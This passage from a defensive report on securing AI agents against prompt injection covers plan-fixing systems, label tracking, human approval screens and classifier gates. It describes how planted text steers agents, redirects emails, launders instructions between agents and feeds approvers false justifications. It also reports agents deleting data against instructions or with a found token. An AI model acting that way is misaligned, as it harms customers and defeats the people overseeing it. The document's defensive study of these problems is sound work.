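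The narrow `reply` tool, which writes only to the customer's stored address, seems to meet this last condition. But `update_contact` still changes a record after the model has read an outsider's email. On a strict reading of the rule, the clerk would have to confirm each change of address, or customers would have to make it themselves on the website. The restriction is sensible because an impostor could use `update_contact` to divert a parcel.

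Meta allows an agent to switch which two properties it has during a session if the switch breaks the attack path. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Splitting the work between sessions doesn't help if the first session leaves notes containing untrusted text for the second.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS might have satisfied the rule, since no outsider's text seems to have contributed to either deletion.

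### Tasks where the email must decide what happens

A fixed plan works well when the user's request already determines the steps. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads. The actions depended on it in only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

Each morning, the clerk at the bicycle firm asks the assistant to "work through the new messages". The tools it will need depend on what those messages say, so nobody can list the tools before the messages have been read.

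FIDES's partial solution is to limit how much the quarantined model can report. The model might answer only "delivery question", "address change" or "other", and the plan would contain a separate branch for each answer. An attacker can't fit an email address or a new instruction into a choice between three options. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well it works.

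An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a stranger's email could start the address-change branch, but it couldn't make the assistant delete an order if no branch deletes orders.

The protection weakens as the plan gains branches. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the planning model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool, and the file's contents determined which instructions ran. Two attacks succeeded as a result. The program was fixed before the agent read the file, as CaMeL requires, but text in the file could still trigger almost any action.

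### False data in a permitted field

Even a plan with no branches can do harm if an attacker controls the data it uses. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so a fixed plan was normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could already include the action the attacker wanted, such as sending money, and the attacker only had to change that action's details.

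Their own agent, Randori, shows how hard it is to block those attacks without losing useful work. Its planning model can mark certain untrusted data in advance as acceptable for a particular purpose, which lets Randori complete about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. When the researchers removed Randori's ability to make these exceptions, the attack failed, but Randori's task completion rate with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

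The bicycle firm has the same problem with the impostor who wants Ines Duarte's parcel. The assistant's job includes changing customers' addresses on request, so the policy has to allow an address from an email in the address field. The label shows that the address came from an email, but not whether Ines Duarte wrote that email. Untrusted text can also affect what a reply says. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the assistant then sends to the right person.

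### When agents pass work to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents can leak data together even when each runs CaMeL correctly. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetches the applicants' details from a database, and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

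The planted instruction doesn't change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinating agent puts the database text into its request to the third agent, which treats everything in that request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted label as it passes from one agent to the next.

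They fixed the problem by splitting each request into two parts. One part contains instructions and can't include anything from a tool. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's planning model can refer to by name but not read. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the split requests. On the professional tasks, splitting requests lowered the completion rate by only a further 3.2 points on average.

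### What the proofs cover

Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no comparable mathematical proof of security, and they found gaps in how its interpreter tracks labels. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the result count as trusted. They also object to how CaMeL retries after a plan fails. An attacker can learn one small fact about secret data from whether a policy blocked the plan, and could learn the rest piece by piece by triggering enough retries.

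Microsoft's researchers proved that, in their model, an agent with correct labels can't copy secret data directly to a place where an outsider may see it. The proof doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. If the bicycle firm's assistant emailed the courier only about customers with unpaid bills, the courier could work out who owed money without seeing a bill. The proof also leaves out clues such as timing, and assumes that the language model always gives the same answer to the same input.

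The LLMbda system has a stronger guarantee, called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing secret data doesn't change what an outsider is likely to see, apart from whether the program finishes. The researchers checked their proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The guarantee applies even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the plan, as long as the plan makes no exceptions for untrusted data. But it assumes that the developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

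No proof can show that the developer chose the right policy. The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, says that even with its method "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved", partly because people have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

Benchmarks can make this work look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues treated a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where attacks could come from. The bicycle firm's developer has no list of attacks to work from, and could easily label the notes field in customers' records as trusted even though it may contain text written by a stranger.

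## Human approval before an action is carried out

CaMeL, Meta's Rule of Two and OWASP's advice on high-impact actions can all leave the final decision to a person, on the assumption that the person will catch problems the software can't.

### What counts as approval

Approval here means that a person sees the exact action before the software carries it out and can refuse it. At the bicycle firm, the clerk would see the recipient and text of each email before it went out.

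Approving a plan is a weaker check than approving each action. If the assistant proposed to "answer 30 messages and correct two addresses", the clerk could agree without learning which addresses it would change. But people seem to read plans more closely than single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a single action. Part of this gap may arise because plans need changes more often.

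Reading a log or summary afterwards doesn't count as approval, because by then the user can't refuse the action. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents ran from start to finish and users inspected only the result.

Human approval shouldn't depend on the model deciding to stop and ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

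### Where the check belongs

OWASP recommends putting the approval step in the tool itself or in the system that receives the request. In its example, an application that writes social media posts asks for the user's approval inside the code that publishes them. The bicycle firm's software could do the same for email:

```
call = next_tool_call_from_model()
if call.tool == "send_email":
    if ask_clerk(call.arguments) != "approve":
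        return "The clerk refused this email."
run(call)
```

When the software itself asks a person to approve each action, the model supplies only the proposed action, so no text in its context window can make the software skip the request for approval. If the developer instead writes "ask before sending" in the standing instructions, the model chooses whether to ask, and a stranger's email could persuade it not to by claiming that the approver has already agreed.

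The software also has to run the same call it showed the clerk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approved action and the executed one can differ. The paper's design ties each approval to the arguments the person reviewed, and checks again if those arguments change.

An approval step in the system that receives the request covers more cases than one in the agent's own tools. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found, so a check in its usual tools might never have run, but the hosting provider, Railway, could have asked the account's owner to approve the deletion. Railway would have needed to ask through a channel the agent couldn't use, such as the owner's phone, because an agent that can send a deletion request can probably also fill in a "confirm" field.

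### What the clerk needs in order to refuse

Approval can stop a harmful action only if all of these are true:

- The screen shows the true action.
- The clerk understands what it will do.
- The clerk pays attention to it.
- The clerk has time to check it.

Suppose the firm still uses its original tools, and a planted instruction changes the recipient of one of thirty drafts. A reply meant for Ines Duarte is addressed to `ines.duarte@exarnple.com`, with "rn" in place of "m". If the screen shows only the assistant's description, "Reply to Ines Duarte about order 4471", even a careful clerk will approve the reply. The clerk could catch the change if the screen showed the full address, but may well misread it.

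The software can compare the address with record 2093 and warn that they differ. That solves the spelling problem, but the clerk still has to find out whether Ines Duarte has a new address. This might take a phone call, which a clerk with 29 other drafts to review may not make.

Now suppose the firm gives the assistant a tool for tidying the database, and the assistant asks for approval to run a job described as "cleaning old items". The command behind it is:

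```
UPDATE customers SET address = NULL
WHERE last_order < '2026-06-01';
```

The description hides what the command does. Showing the command is more honest, but many clerks don't read SQL, and even a programmer couldn't tell from it how many customers it affects. The software can run the command provisionally, count the rows and display "This will erase the postal addresses of 4,000 customers". The clerk can then see that something is wrong without inspecting 4,000 records. But if the job should have affected 3,900 customers, the clerk probably wouldn't notice the extra hundred from the count alone.

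Real approval screens often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

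Hossain and colleagues tested how much better screens help. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe, in email, shared documents and purchasing. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
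| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The statement of combined effect was meant for cases where the final action looks harmless. In one case, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but a planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the attachment. The recipient and file name both look right, so a person can catch the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step.

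People clearly approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw more information. The benefit of the combined statement over the log is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they took twice as long as with the short description. At that pace, thirty emails would take the clerk about 17 minutes instead of eight.

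### How closely people look

Half of the actions in the volunteers' test were unsafe, but in ordinary work almost every request is harmless. The person approving requests therefore has little reason to stay alert.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and its August 2026 post reports 97%. A careful person would also accept most routine requests, so these figures don't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

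The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic alternative. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall within a session, which matches what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to accept them without reading them.

People were more alert in Yan's study, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions, but 12 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

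The two studies differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that unwanted actions were common in Yan's test and appeared after only a few requests. The bicycle firm's clerk might see one malicious draft in several months, which would be closer to the testers' situation.

A person can also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. They readily found faults that made a test fail but often missed those that didn't, while remaining highly confident. Similarly, a polite, accurate email reply addressed to the wrong person gives the reviewer no obvious sign of a fault.

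*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve every action can make a system less safe. In its model, a reviewer's attention is limited, and a system that asks 500 times a day is less safe than one that asks five times. The model assumes that people tire, and the researchers didn't test the result on people. Yan's data don't show the effect over a short session. A group that received only ten requests, because a language model had approved the rest, blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no more than the group that received all 18.

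### A false reason for a true action

In Sotiropoulos's example of Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant falsely claims to have checked it against policy. This attack would work even if the screen showed the correct amount and account number, because the worker is deceived about the reason for paying. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* calls such invented justifications "fake explainability". It also lists emotional manipulation and missing confirmation steps among common patterns.

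According to Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, OWASP describes the agent as an untraceable "bad influence" on the person who takes the final, audited action. If an assistant misleads an employee into approving a payment, the payment system's log would show only that an authorised employee approved it, so an investigator may blame the wrong party. The firm would also need to keep a record of what the assistant told the employee.

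*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice that an attacker has compromised their agent. The 303 participants each completed three of nine realistic tasks. In one task, a malicious email made a mail assistant send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

With a single warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed a possible problem, compared with 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% when an alert interrupted the work. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall finding that most participants noticed no problem. Participants also weren't deciding whether to approve a particular action, and having to decide might have made them more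 careful.

An agent's summary can mislead the person who relies on it, because of an attack or an ordinary mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A payment approval screen should therefore take its facts from the payment system. For example, it could show that the supplier's account number changed yesterday, whatever the agent has written about policy.

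### Asking less often

If reviewers' attention is limited, developers can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside the firm. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person, who can correct its details before it runs.

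At the bicycle firm, the agent could send a routine reply to the customer's stored address without approval. An email to a new address would need the clerk's approval, and an address change while a parcel was on its way would need the manager's. The clerk and manager would then have a few decisions to make a day, each with a reason to look closely.

Letting users write the rules worked less well in Yan's study. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting or spending. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised, but the result doesn't support the idea that writing rules makes people stricter.

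*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with enough expertise to judge the output, and not giving the job to someone who benefits from approval. For example, a clerk who wants to clear a mailbox quickly has a reason to approve an unusual request, so a manager may be a better judge of it.

### Delayed email and reversible deletion

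A delay gives people time to check an action without having to respond immediately. The small program that sends the firm's replies could hold each one for 30 minutes, so the clerk could look through the queue once instead of responding to thirty separate requests. Software could also check the queue for patterns that no single draft reveals, such as the same unfamiliar link in ten replies. If neither a person nor software checks the queue, a harmful email will still be sent after 30 minutes.

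Deletion is easier to make reversible. Instead of removing a record, the tool can mark it as deleted:

```
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now()
WHERE customer_id = 2093;
```

When the assistant marks a record as deleted, ordinary searches skip it. A separate program, with a login that the assistant can't use, removes the record after 30 days, so the assistant never needs the DELETE right. Until then, a clerk can restore the record by clearing one field. When an address changes, the database can keep the old one in a history table that the assistant can't edit. A mistake then takes a few minutes to fix, provided someone notices it before a parcel goes to the wrong house.

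### Letting a classifier decide

Software can also take over routine approvals. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several of its plans in August 2026, uses a language model as a classifier to allow or block actions. The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the current project, since developers can normally review and reverse such edits. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reconsiders only those. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to involve a person.

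On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The share of dangerous actions it misses depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
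| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, tested independently | 81% |

The first figure rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The last figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test focused on requests that left the extent of the user's permission unclear, and many of the misses were file edits that the classifier never examined. The rate therefore doesn't apply to everyday use, but the test exposed a real weakness that Anthropic also found in its own misses. In those cases, the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

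The classifier blocked 89% of the testers' commands, while people blocked only 13.6%. A person who reads every request carefully might still do better than the classifier, and Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

In the support assistant, this design would also hide customers' requests from the classifier. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps text planted in tool results away from the classifier and prevents the agent from arguing for its own action. But the clerk's only message is "work through the new messages", and Ines Duarte's request to change her address arrives in a tool result. The classifier would have to judge the call to `update_customer` without seeing whether any customer had asked for it. Giving it the email would let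 it check, but would also expose it to anything else a stranger had written there.
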